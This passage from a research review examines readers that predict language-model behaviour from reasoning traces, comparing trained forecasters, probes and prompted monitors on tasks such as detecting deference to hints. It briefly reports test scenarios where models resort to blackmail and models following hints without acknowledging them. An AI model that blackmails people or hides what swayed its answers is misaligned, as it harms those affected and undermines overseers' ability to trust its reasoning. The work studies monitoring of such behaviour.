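and the ceiling is about 0.81, even for a reader that returns every true rate exactly. If the prompts are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ceiling drops to about 0.57, and it takes forty runs per prompt to bring it back to 0.81. A correlation of 0.5 could thus be mediocre on one dataset and close to the best possible on another.

Since nobody knows the true rates, R has to be estimated from the data. The usual method is to split the runs into two halves, correlate the labels from each half, and convert that correlation r into R = 2r/(1 + r). The halves must not share any measurements. Duan studied how much different training runs improved a model on individual mathematics problems, and at first subtracted the same estimate of the original model's success rate from every run's result. Using separate estimates for the two sides lowered the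 ceiling from 0.89 to 0.80 for one model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for another. Counterfactual labels have the same weakness, because every label for a prompt uses the same value of c_orig. Levy and colleagues don't report a ceiling for either task. Their comparisons between readers are still fair, since all the readers are scored against the same labels, but it is hard to tell how much better a reader could do.

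### What the labels cost

A prompt with 20 removable statements needs 10 runs in its original form and 10 for each deletion, or 210 in total. Levy and colleagues used 5,628 prompts for counterfactual sensitivity. If each had 20 statements, labelling them would take nearly 1.2 million runs, each possibly thousands of tokens long.

With a fixed budget, one has to choose between more prompts and more runs per prompt. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked this out for average scores on coding problems. If w is the average variance between runs on the same problem and b the variance between problems, the best number of repeats is

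k = √((w / b) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run)).

On their benchmark w/b was 0.28, so five repeats were best if obtaining a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. If new problems were free, one run on each would give the most precise average, but estimating w requires at least two. The formula doesn't apply to labelling a single prompt, where only repeats reduce the error. It does suggest that a training set can use rough labels on many prompts, and that the labels based on many repeats belong in the test set.

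Ivanova and colleagues did this for a task in which a reader gets the beginning of a trace and predicts whether the target will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Their training set had 46,160 partial traces, each labelled by where the original trace ended. The test set had only 58 partial traces, with 50 new continuations of each. They labelled a partial trace "yes" if at least 45 of the continuations stopped between 20 and 60 tokens later, and "no" if at least 45 went on past 200 tokens or never stopped. They discarded all other partial traces. An outcome with a true rate of 0.7 would reach 45 out of 50 less than once in a thousand attempts, so the labels are very reliable. However, the test contains only clear-cut cases, and a reader that passes it may still do badly on mixed ones.

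Labels from the same prompt are not independent, so a test set contains less evidence than its number of labels suggests. When Zhou and colleagues ran models five times on each of 99 problems and treated the 495 results as independent, the margins of error for new problems were about half as wide as they should have been. The counterfactual test set of Levy and colleagues has 16,320 labels from only 281 prompts, and 81 logic puzzles supply nearly three quarters of the labels. Levy and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole prompts.

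### Restarting partway through a trace

Answering questions about a step in the trace, rather than a part of the prompt, requires restarting the target partway through the trace. Macar and colleagues used restarts to find where a hidden hint takes effect. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's suggestion made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish 100 times from each point. The chance of the suggested answer usually rose gradually along the trace, so a label naming one sentence as the place where the hint acted would have been wrong for most of these traces.

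After a step is deleted, the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later, which makes the step look unimportant when it was only postponed. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content did not reappear in the rest of the trace. In test scenarios where models resort to blackmail, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important when each was deleted only once. The stricter method showed that sentences laying out a plan mattered more, while sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on the decision.

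### What makes a test sound

Ivanova and colleagues set four criteria for a task. It should be objective, meaning that its labels are reliable enough for someone else to regenerate them from scratch and get roughly the same dataset. It should be nontrivial, because researchers can't use a task to show that a new method adds anything if a strong language model already solves it by reading the trace. It should be tractable, meaning that the information needed to solve it is available. They aren't sure that one of their own tasks meets this criterion. That task, which is close to rerun consistency, is to tell from a single trace whether its answer is the usual one for that prompt or a rare one. The data should also contain no shortcuts that let a reader score well without detecting the property being tested.

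Length is the most obvious shortcut. A long partial trace is more likely to be near its end, so a reader could predict when the target will stop just by counting words. Ivanova and colleagues prevented this by putting equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each 500-token range of their test set.

A reader may also recognise the prompt and predict the label without using the trace, if the target behaves the same way almost every time on that question. One control is to balance positive and negative examples within each prompt and keep all runs of a prompt in either the training or the test data. Balancing won't work for counterfactual sensitivity, because the label belongs to a part of the prompt and not to a particular trace. The alternative is to train a second reader without the trace and compare the two. Levy and colleagues did this and found that the trace helped a great deal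 for rerun consistency but hardly at all for counterfactual sensitivity, where the rank correlation was 0.723 with the trace and 0.714 without it.

An interpreter that reads activations can also take a shortcut. If a test hides the first half of a trace and asks about it, the activations in the second half still contain information about the hidden words, because the model computed those activations with the hidden words in its context. The interpreter could recover the missing text and outscore one that reads only the visible text, without understanding the target any better. Hiding the end of the trace avoids this, because activations can't depend on tokens the model has not yet produced.

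Tests for deference, like the professor's hint, are especially easy to get wrong. If the hint is always false, a capable reader can solve the problem itself and guess that the target deferred whenever the target's answer is wrong. Ivanova and colleagues found that language models could do this almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) They switched to hints that were always correct, so that the target would be right whether it worked out the answer or copied it.

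A target may also follow a suggestion because it was unsure to begin with. To separate uncertainty from sycophancy, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, ran seven models 50 to 100 times on each question before applying any pressure. They then let a model choose an answer, had a user propose a different, wrong one, and recorded how often the model switched. On economics questions, the models switched an average of 10.1 percent of the time when all the earlier runs had agreed and 37.6 percent when they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 7.0 and 77.2 percent, though some models showed little difference.

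The control counts only questions on which the target was certain beforehand, but a finite number of runs can't prove certainty. A model that gives its usual answer 99 percent of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of giving it in all of 100 runs. The train question is weaker evidence, because the target answered B in only ten runs out of ten before the hint. A target that answers B 75 percent of the time would do that in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs.

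Ivanova and colleagues checked how much the model's uncertainty could explain in their test of deference. The test uses stories about moral conflicts and a user who states a preference. They interrupted each trace after every sentence, made the model answer immediately, and measured how evenly its probabilities were spread over the options. A classifier given only this measure reached an AUC of 0.83, about as good as their best methods. A reader that does well on this test may therefore have learned to recognise when the model is uncertain.

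The labels in that test are also limited because repeated runs show how a suggestion changes the distribution of answers, but not which individual runs it changed. Ivanova and colleagues labelled a run as deferential if it agreed with the user on a story where the user's preference had raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points, from below 15 percent. If agreement rose from just under 15 to 45 percent, about a third of the agreeing runs would have agreed anyway. The researchers adjust their scores for this, but the labels of individual runs remain uncertain.

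Even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on one benchmark fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 26 points, after subtracting noise. As few as ten tokens had a measurable effect. So when the target's answer changes after a deletion, the cause may be the altered wording rather than the missing information. One can check by replacing the professor's opinion with an irrelevant sentence of the same length and seeing whether the answer still changes from C to B.

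## Training a reader on the text of the traces

Once repeated runs have supplied the labels, training a reader is ordinary supervised learning. In June 2026, Levy and colleagues trained their Behavior Forecasters this way for two target models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. Most of the experiments used OLMo, which has 7 billion parameters. Its developers have published its training data, so researchers can check that the test questions were not in it.

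The questions came from three datasets. In FEVEROUS, the target reads evidence from Wikipedia and decides whether it supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. In RuleTaker, the target reads a list of facts and rules and decides whether a conclusion is true or false. TreeCut contains mathematical word problems, some of which lack the information needed to solve them. The removable parts of the prompt were pieces of evidence in FEVEROUS, statements in RuleTaker and paragraphs in TreeCut. The researchers left TreeCut out for Qwen3.5-2B because its traces on those problems were too long for their hardware.

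### Building the forecaster

A forecaster starts as a copy of the target, with the same architecture and weights. A model's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens so far, so an unmodified copy that reads a finished trace computes the same activations as the target did while writing it. The forecaster therefore begins with the target's internal states as well as its text, whereas an outside reader such as GPT-5.4 has only the text. Training then changes the copy's weights, and its activations drift away from the target's.

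The reader's input is a single run, consisting of one prompt, trace and answer, because a service normally has only one run when it decides whether to show an answer, flag it or pass it to a person.

Levy and colleagues replaced the layer that produces next-token probabilities with a small network, called a prediction head, that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The forecaster writes no text and needs only one forward pass. They estimate that it uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the frontier models they compared it with, which reason at length before replying.

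The two tasks need different heads. For counterfactual sensitivity, the forecaster has to score every removable part of the prompt. Levy and colleagues repeat the prompt after the answer and compute the scores in the second copy, where every token can draw on the full prompt, the trace and the answer. Activations can't depend on later tokens, so in the train question those at the professor's sentence in the first copy contain nothing about the trace or the answer.

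The head gives each token of the repeated prompt a raw score z. The forecast for a part s is

â(s) = σ(average of z over the tokens in s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the scores in the professor's sentence average 3, the forecast is 0.95. Training minimises the cross-entropy −a ln â − (1 − a) ln(1 − â), where a is the measured label and â is the forecast. A forecast of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 if the label is 1 and about 3 if the label is 0, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. Someone has to divide the prompt into parts beforehand, because the forecaster doesn't decide where one part ends and the next begins.

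Rerun consistency is one number for the whole run, and the evidence for it could be anywhere in a trace of any length. To predict it, the head uses **learned pooling**. The head compares each of twelve learned query vectors with the activations at every token, then uses how well they match as weights to average the activations over the whole run. One query could, for instance, come to pick out places where the target restarts a calculation. A small network combines the twelve averages into a single forecast, and training minimises the squared difference between the forecast and the label.

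Each task gets its own copy of the target, which is trained together with the head for two passes over the data. Setting aside a tenth of the prompts for validation left 4,784 training prompts for counterfactual sensitivity and 3,825 for rerun consistency, where each prompt supplied five traces. The main comparison with other readers used no validation set, so it had about 5,350 and 4,275 training prompts, respectively. Training took less than 24 hours on four Nvidia H200 GPUs.

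### Forecasters against naive readers

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 served as naive readers and produced the same kind of score as the forecaster. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured labels.

| Reader | OLMo, counterfactual sensitivity | OLMo, rerun consistency | Qwen, counterfactual sensitivity | Qwen, rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.653 | 0.740 |
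| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Single-position probe | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.016 | 0.206 |
| Target reading its own run | 0.226 | 0.159 | – | – |

The single-position probes are standard signals that need no training. For counterfactual sensitivity, the probe is the attention from the final answer to each part of the prompt. For rerun consistency, it is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Both use data only from where the target gives its answer, and both perform far worse than the forecaster on the pooled data.

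Levy and colleagues also prompted OLMo to make the forecasts about its own runs. It did worst when it received the run as a document (0.167 and −0.025) and somewhat better when the question came as the next turn of the same conversation, which is the setup shown in the table. So having the target's weights is not enough to make a model a good reader.

The forecaster has a large lead in rerun consistency on both targets. In counterfactual sensitivity on OLMo, it leads Opus 4.6 by only 0.041 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.068, one-sided p = 0.037), but it leads the better naive reader on each of the three datasets, by 0.02 to 0.04.

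For OLMo, most of the forecaster's pooled advantage on rerun consistency comes from one synthetic dataset, the logic puzzles. It was far ahead only there, scoring 0.627 compared with 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Opus 4.6. On FEVEROUS, Opus 4.6 scored 0.607, the forecaster 0.580, and the answer's log-probability alone 0.495. On TreeCut, the forecaster scored 0.140 and everything else scored below 0.1.

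It is also unclear how well the naive readers could have done with different prompts. Levy and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt on 100 evaluation examples and kept the best one for each reader, which helps the readers a little. But the chosen prompts for counterfactual sensitivity use a different scale from the labels. Under these prompts, the reader should answer 0 if the original answer would still be more likely than a different one after the deletion, and 1 if it would not. Suppose a deletion lowers the share of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The label is 0.33, but a reader that follows the prompt exactly would answer 0. It would therefore give the same score to many parts with different labels.

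The naive readers saw no labelled examples either, while the forecaster saw thousands, so its lead reflects familiarity with both the way OLMo uses words and the labels, such as how often OLMo's answers to logic puzzles are unstable. Putting a few dozen labelled runs in a frontier model's prompt would have helped separate these two effects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to both models, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with the newer ones. A lead of 0.04 could easily have disappeared. The gap in rerun consistency is much wider, but the naive readers' lack of information about the labels may explain part of that too.

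### Does the forecaster read the reasoning?

Levy and colleagues retrained the OLMo forecaster with parts of the input or the design removed. These are the resulting rank correlations:

| Variant | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, trace, answer, prompt again | 0.723 | 0.554 |
| Prompt, trace, answer | 0.578 | 0.568 |
| Prompt, answer, prompt again | 0.714 | – |
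| Prompt, answer | – | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Frozen copy, only the head trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |

Removing the reasoning tokens substantially lowers rerun consistency, from 0.568 to 0.316. The paper says it substantially hurts counterfactual sensitivity too, but that drop is only 0.009, which is too small to mean much because each variant was trained only once. The same full design scored 0.731 in the main comparison, where it had more training prompts, so a modest change in the training data changed the score about as much as removing the whole trace did.

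Repeating the prompt raised the score for counterfactual sensitivity from 0.578 to 0.723. Without the repetition, the scores come from the first copy of the prompt, whose tokens can't draw on the trace or the answer, so adding both after the prompt unsurprisingly made almost no difference. With the repetition, the forecaster can judge each statement in light of the whole problem. In a logic puzzle, a statement matters if the derivation depends on it, and a model can work that out from the puzzle. Levy and colleagues don't report a variant with the prompt given twice and nothing in between, which would show whether the answer helps at all.

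The counterfactual forecaster is therefore mainly a model of which parts of a prompt OLMo depends on. Its forecasts can be useful, and for many purposes their source doesn't matter, but it does matter for Levy and colleagues' broader conclusion that traces carry information about future behaviour that naive reading misses. The forecaster without the trace, at 0.714, did at least as well as Opus 4.6 with the trace, at 0.690. Beating a naive reader on this task is thus no evidence that the trace contains anything the naive reader overlooked, and that evidence has to come from rerun consistency.

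The trace clearly helps there. The forecaster that saw only the prompt scored 0.348, which is 0.032 higher than the one that also saw the answer. In principle, seeing the answer should raise the score, because a run that ends in an unusual answer has a low label. The 0.032 difference therefore gives a rough idea of how much a single training run can be off, and the effect of the trace is about eight times as large.

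What the forecaster uses from the trace is less clear. A network with random starting weights, and so no prior information about English or OLMo, reached 0.477 on rerun consistency after training on fewer than 4,000 prompts, well above both frontier readers. It probably relied on simple features, such as the length of the trace, the frequency of certain tokens or the question's source dataset.

A forecaster trained on traces may be relying partly on their length. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tests predictors of how consistently two language-model agents behave across repeated runs. The best predictor used activations from the agents' fourth step and reached an AUC of 0.97 in the most favourable setting. The length of the agents' written thoughts scored between 0.00 and 0.10 in all four settings. An AUC of 0 means a perfect ranking in reverse order, so flipping the ranking by length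 would have separated consistent from inconsistent cases almost completely. Thought length is known only after a run has finished, which made it useless for early warning, but a Behavior Forecaster always reads finished runs. Levy and colleagues report no baseline that uses length alone. If long traces from OLMo tend to end in unstable answers, the forecaster could learn this quickly, and a naive reader could probably use it too if told.

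Length probably doesn't explain all of the score. Starting from OLMo's weights raised it from 0.477 to 0.568, so the pretrained network picked up a signal that a network trained from scratch couldn't learn from the same data. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, suggest what such a signal might look like. They gave two models stories about moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was right 72.3 percent of the time without the suggestion and 62.5 percent with it. They manually searched 500 of its responses to prompts with the suggestion and found 113 that acknowledged it. For Gemma-4-E4B-it, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 72.6 percent, and only 4 of 500 responses acknowledged the suggestion.

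To find less obvious effects, Im and colleagues kept a response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every position under the two prompts. They then trained a small module to edit the activations so that one prompt produced the other's probabilities, and checked which edits mattered. Many of the edits that mattered were at the question's wording and at filler tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. The effects appeared in word choice. For example, undoing the suggestion's influence in Gemma's activations made the model more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious".

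No person would conclude from one such word that a suggestion had influenced the model, but a reader trained on thousands of traces could learn the association, just as it could learn that certain phrases accompany unstable answers. The importance of spaces and line breaks also suggests one reason to start from a copy of the target, since the copy computes the activations that the target had at those positions and an outside reader does not. It is unknown whether Behavior Forecasters use either kind of signal.

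The last two rows of the table show tests of the design. Levy and colleagues conclude that a forecaster needs both end-to-end training and the target's weights to perform well. Freezing the copy and training only the head lowered rerun consistency to 0.475 and counterfactual sensitivity to 0.245. Counterfactual sensitivity may have dropped more because its head works on one token at a time and depends on the copy to bring the relevant evidence there, whereas the head for rerun consistency can collect evidence from the whole run through its queries.

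The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about the target's weights. The experiment compares OLMo's weights only with random ones, so it shows that pretraining helps, but not that OLMo's weights are better than those of another pretrained model of similar size. Whether they are better matters to anyone who wants to forecast a closed model, whose weights are unavailable.

### New questions and new datasets

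A forecaster is much more useful if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. In the easiest test of this, Levy and colleagues trained the forecaster on three kinds of FEVEROUS claims and tested it on a fourth, claims that involve numbers. It scored 0.565 on counterfactual sensitivity, compared with 0.463 for Opus 4.6 and 0.322 for GPT-5.4. On rerun consistency it scored 0.311, compared with 0.173 for Opus 4.6 and 0.223 for GPT-5.4.

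In a harder test, they trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, first without any training on it and then after fine-tuning on it for up to about 600 steps. The last column gives the score of whichever naive reader did better on that dataset in the main comparison.

| Task and new dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Better naive reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sensitivity, FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
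| Counterfactual sensitivity, RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Rerun consistency, FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| Rerun consistency, RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.245 |
| Rerun consistency, TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.058 |

Before fine-tuning, the forecaster did worse than a naive reader in five of the six cases. Its forecasts of rerun consistency on the logic puzzles, the dataset where the fully trained forecaster had its biggest lead, were no better than chance in rank order. Whatever it had learned about unstable answers from fact-checking and word problems did not carry over to the puzzles.

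After fine-tuning, it won five of the six. But the 600 steps of fine-tuning amount to two passes over the new dataset's entire training portion, about as much as the main forecaster saw of it. The results are also close to those of the main forecaster, which scored 0.660, 0.668 and 0.840 on counterfactual sensitivity for the same datasets. Showing that the earlier training helped would require a comparison with a fresh copy of OLMo trained on the new dataset alone, and there is none. So the experiment shows that a forecaster can learn a new dataset, but not that it needs fewer labels to do so. Someone with a new kind of question will probably have to run the target many times again.

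Levy and colleagues did include a fresh copy for a new kind of forecast. The target had answered FEVEROUS questions with a hint in the prompt, and the forecaster had to estimate the probability that it would have answered differently without the hint. For the train question, the right forecast would be close to 1. The test used 610 traces from 122 questions, with two strong hint wordings absent from the training data. A forecaster that started from the counterfactual-sensitivity model reached a rank correlation of 0.800, compared with 0.768 for Opus 4.6, 0.732 for a forecaster that started directly from OLMo, and 0.668 for GPT-5.4.

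This is better evidence that practice on one task helps with a related one. The lead over Opus 4.6 is less certain. With 122 independent questions, a correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is as large as the lead, though a question-by-question comparison could be more precise. The test also has no version without the trace, so a model that can tell what the target would normally answer could do well without learning anything from the reasoning.

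### Other readers trained on text

No replication of the forecasting results seems to have appeared since June, but two later studies trained text readers on related tasks. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether a reader can tell that a hint changed an answer. They first fine-tuned the target, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to rely on hints to varying degrees, then had it solve school mathematics problems and answer common-sense questions. As in the deference test by Ivanova and colleagues, the hints always gave the correct answer, and the labels came from running the target with and without the hint.

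When the target wrote out its reasoning, the reader fine-tuned on that text averaged an AUC of about 0.92 on mathematics and 0.68 on common-sense questions. Qwen3-14B with only a prompt reached about 0.88 and 0.67. Training added little, in contrast to the rerun-consistency results of Levy and colleagues.

Ferreira and colleagues traced the difference between the two subjects to contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. In mathematics, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79 percent of the cases that relied on the hint and 4 percent of the others. A naive reader can see this as easily as a trained one. For common-sense questions, they counted how often the reasoning didn't mention the chosen option, which happened in only 26 percent of the hint-dependent cases and 7 percent of the others. The target usually produced reasoning that fitted the hinted answer on these questions.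 When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-dependent cases with reasoning from random other examples, the trained reader's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. So it could detect a mismatch, but it found few other signs that the target had relied on the hint. The traces in this study were bare equations or a few sentences, which leaves less room for telltale habits than the thousands of words OLMo produces.

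Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, as a more general reader. Its input includes a description of a behaviour to look for, such as giving in to a suggestion or leaking private data, and its output is the probability that the behaviour shaped the run. The training set had 17,812 such queries about 8,796 traces and covered eleven categories. The score is the share of true cases the reader catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly rules out, so a reader that is right on 83 percent of each gets 0.69.

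When given a precise description of the behaviour, OwlSight scored 0.70 on average, and Qwen3.8-Flash, the best of four prompted general-purpose models, scored 0.68. With only a broad description, such as privacy leakage in general, OwlSight scored 0.67 and Qwen3.8-Flash scored 0.55. The prompted model came close to the trained one when told exactly what to look for, which supports the suspicion that the naive readers in the forecasting study did poorly partly because of their instructions.

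Many of these labels came from language models that had read the traces, so matching them partly means agreeing with another naive reader. One of the tests avoids this by comparing the target's behaviour with and without a planted suggestion. On stories about moral conflicts with a first-person suggestion, OwlSight scored 0.60 with a precise description and 0.72 with a broad one, while the best prompted models scored 0.27 and 0.14 respectively. Training also gave a large advantage on rerun consistency, which is also measured from behaviour.

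Yan and colleagues also trained and tested OwlSight on traces from models other than its own backbone, and two of the test models supplied no training data. A text reader therefore doesn't always need the target's weights. This is encouraging for interpreting closed models whose traces are visible, although the study didn't test forecasts of future behaviour.

### What remains untested

The Behavior Forecasters have been tested on only two small target models, each with traces of at most 8,000 tokens. The main obstacle to using longer traces is memory, and there are ways around it. OwlSight's developers trained it on traces of up to 264,000 tokens by splitting long traces into overlapping windows and averaging the two highest scores. This method suits a search for one incriminating passage, but it may work less well for predicting rerun consistency if the signs of an unstable answer are spread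 thinly over the whole trace.

The answers were also unusually simple. Each answer in the three datasets is a letter, a truth value, a number or a statement that the answer is unknown. For essays, software or an agent's actions, someone would first have to define what counts as the same answer, and any arbitrariness in that definition would also affect the labels.

A forecaster's output also doesn't include a reason for the target's behavior. From a score near 1 for the professor's sentence, a developer can learn which part of the prompt to look at, but not what in it swayed the target. A rerun consistency of 0.4 is even less informative. *Would this change your answer?* raises the related objection that predicting the effect of a change has little use in itself, because one could make the change and run the model. A forecaster is still useful when there are too many queries to rerun, provided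 they resemble the labelled ones. For a new kind of question, the transfer results suggest running the target first.

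## Choosing a reader, and testing it on unfamiliar data

Fine-tuning a copy of the target, as Levy and colleagues did, takes thousands of labelled prompts and up to a day on expensive hardware. A developer who wants to know one particular thing about a target's traces can first try something cheaper, such as a small classifier or a prompted off-the-shelf language model. Ivanova and colleagues compared eight of these cheaper readers on their nine tasks, most of which use traces from the open model Qwen3-32B. They also tested the readers on unfamiliar data, because a deployed reader will eventually meet questions its builders didn't foresee.

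### How the readers work

The simplest reader counts words and ignores their order. It gives each word in a trace the value

(times the word occurs in the trace) × ln(number of traces / number of traces that contain it),

a weighting called TF-IDF. If 990 of 1,000 traces contain "wait", each occurrence of "wait" adds only 0.01. If 100 of them contain "professor", each occurrence adds 2.3. A logistic regression learns a weight for every word from labelled traces, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability.

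Probes apply the same kind of sum to activations. A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer, typically at the last token, and returns

σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. An attention probe first averages the activations over almost the whole trace, with learned weights that favour informative tokens. This resembles the learned pooling in the Behavior Forecasters, except that the target's own weights stay frozen. A sparse-autoencoder probe relies on a separately trained network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The probe records the highest value of each feature in the trace and fits a logistic regression to the features that correlate best with the labels.

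The other four readers are prompts for GPT-5.2, which reasons about the trace before it replies. Each prompt contains a task description, either alone (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples (few-shot), and GPT-5.2 returns either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 100.

| Reader | Input | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | Text | 286 to 46,160, depending on the task |
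| Linear or attention probe | Activations | The same |
| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Activations, and an autoencoder for this target | The same |
| Prompted monitor, yes or no | Text | None, or a handful |
| Prompted monitor, 0 to 100 | Text | A few dozen or more, to set a threshold |

The last row needs labels because a score of 60 doesn't mean yes or no until someone chooses a threshold. For the probes and scoring monitors, Ivanova and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on a validation set, then kept it fixed for all later tests.

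### A score that penalises one-sided answers

They score yes-or-no tasks by multiplying the share of real cases caught (the true-positive rate) by the share of other cases ruled out (the true-negative rate), as Yan and colleagues did for OwlSight. A reader that ignores its input and answers yes with probability p gets p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so they treat 0.25 as chance.

On the task of predicting when the target will stop thinking, the zero-shot yes-or-no monitor answered yes for 97 percent of the partial traces. If its answers were unrelated to the truth, its score would be 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03. Its accuracy would still be 50 percent, since half the examples are positive. Its F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall but ignores true negatives, would be 0.66, which looks much better than 0.03.

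The test has 29 positive and 29 negative examples, so a reader that answers no only twice can identify at most two of the negatives. This limits its score to 0.07, even if both of those answers are correct. A score below 0.25 may therefore mean only that the reader gives one answer much more often than the other, not that it tends to give the wrong answer.

### Results on four tasks

The size of the tests varies a lot, as does what counts as unfamiliar data.

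| Task | Test on familiar data | Test on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Will the target stop thinking soon? | 58 partial traces on mathematics puzzles | The same 58, after training and tuning on other subjects |
| How will it answer a follow-up question? | 86 traces on ethical dilemmas | 88 traces on mathematics puzzles |
| Did it defer to the user? | 1,937 runs on 55 moral conflicts | 4,633 runs on 98 possibly sarcastic comments |
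| Did it defer to a professor? | 1,218 runs on 119 questions | 1,196 runs on 20 questions about everyday physical tasks |

Predicting when the target will stop is hard because Qwen3-32B often rechecks a finished answer, in one example 13 times without changing it. Every partial trace in the test breaks off just before the target states an answer, so each looks as if it could be about to end. All three kinds of probe reached an AUC above 0.90 after training on other subjects, while the GPT-5.2 monitors scored below chance. The monitors that returned a number had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.62 even when tuned on mathematics. With 29 examples of each kind, an AUC of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.07, so these monitors may rank the traces no better than guessing would. The gap between them and the probes is too large for the small sample to explain.

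The word-frequency model also beat every monitor by a wide margin using only the text, so the monitors' lack of activations can't explain their failure. The words contained the information, but GPT-5.2 didn't have thousands of labelled traces from which to learn what those words indicate in this target.

Every reader failed at the follow-up task. In this task, Qwen3-32B answers a dilemma and then rates its confidence from 1 to 10. A reader has to predict, from the reasoning trace alone, whether the rating will be higher or lower than usual for that prompt. In one dilemma, about whether to confess to a teacher about neglected homework, two traces both ended in a decision to confess, but the average rating was 9.67 after one and 6.87 after the other.

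No reader scored above 0.48 on the dilemmas, which corresponds to classifying about 69 percent of each class correctly. On mathematics puzzles, the monitors were near chance, and the probes and the word-frequency model fell almost to zero. One reason for these low scores is that when the target gives its rating, its context includes its earlier answer but not its earlier trace. A reader must therefore predict the answer from the trace and then the rating from the answer. The trained readers also had only 286 examples to learn from.

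Detecting deference to a user looked much easier on stories about moral conflicts, where the linear probe scored 0.81 and the few-shot yes-or-no monitor 0.83. Ivanova and colleagues then tested the readers on another kind of question, where a user gave an opinion on whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. The probes and monitors dropped to chance, and the word-frequency model's score fell the least.

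With the professor's hint, which is always correct in these tests, the monitors scored highest on familiar data, at 0.77, while the other readers scored between 0.60 and 0.66. On the physical tasks, such as getting permanent marker off a wall, the attention probe scored highest, at 0.67, while the zero-shot monitors fell to 0.46 and the word-frequency model to 0.40.

That ranking is less certain than 1,196 runs would suggest, because the runs come from only 20 questions. It is also unclear how much the subject changed, because the write-up describes the familiar questions as moral dilemmas in one place and as mostly science and medicine in another.

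Averaged over the seven yes-or-no tasks, every trained classifier did better on unfamiliar data than every monitor. But seven is a small number of tasks, and no reader did best on all of them.

### A missing signal or a misplaced threshold

A reader's performance can drop sharply on new data for two reasons. The evidence it relies on may no longer separate positive from negative examples. Or the evidence may still separate them, but the scores the reader assigns have all shifted, so nearly every example falls on one side of the old threshold.

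A linear probe shows how the shift can happen. Suppose that traces about sarcasm differ from traces about moral conflicts by some fixed vector v, simply because the subject is different. The sum inside the probe becomes

w · (h + v) + b = (w · h + b) + w · v,

so every trace's sum moves by the same amount, and their order stays the same. Three deferential traces might now get 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three others 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5 the probe answers no six times and scores 0 × 1 = 0. With a threshold of 0.25 it makes no mistakes.

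AUC distinguishes the two failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. In this example it is 1. If the six scores were in random order, the AUC would be around 0.5, and moving the threshold wouldn't help. A low score with a high AUC suggests that the threshold is the problem, while a low AUC means that this reader no longer has a usable signal, though another reader might still find one.

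The zero-shot monitor for the stopping task shows the effect of the threshold alone, because it had no training and was tested on the same traces with each threshold. With a threshold chosen on mathematics data, it answered yes 76 percent of the time. With one chosen on 44 chemistry examples, it answered yes 93 percent of the time, which limits its score to 0.14 however well it ranks the traces.

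Another task shows the same problem more clearly because the monitors' ranking was good. Gemma 3 27B is repeatedly told that its answer is wrong, and the prompt offers it a command for deleting itself if it gets frustrated. The readers predict whether it will use the command in its next reply. The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes scored far higher than the monitors on the 100 test conversations. But the monitors that gave scores had AUCs similar to the probes', which means they ranked the conversations about as well and scored lower because of their thresholds.

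Ivanova and colleagues think thresholds also explain much of the collapse in scores on deference to a user, since the AUCs there held up better than the scores. They make the same argument about the attention probe on the follow-up question, where its score was near zero but its AUC was 0.6. That is weak evidence, because an AUC of 0.6 on 88 traces is less than two standard errors above guessing.

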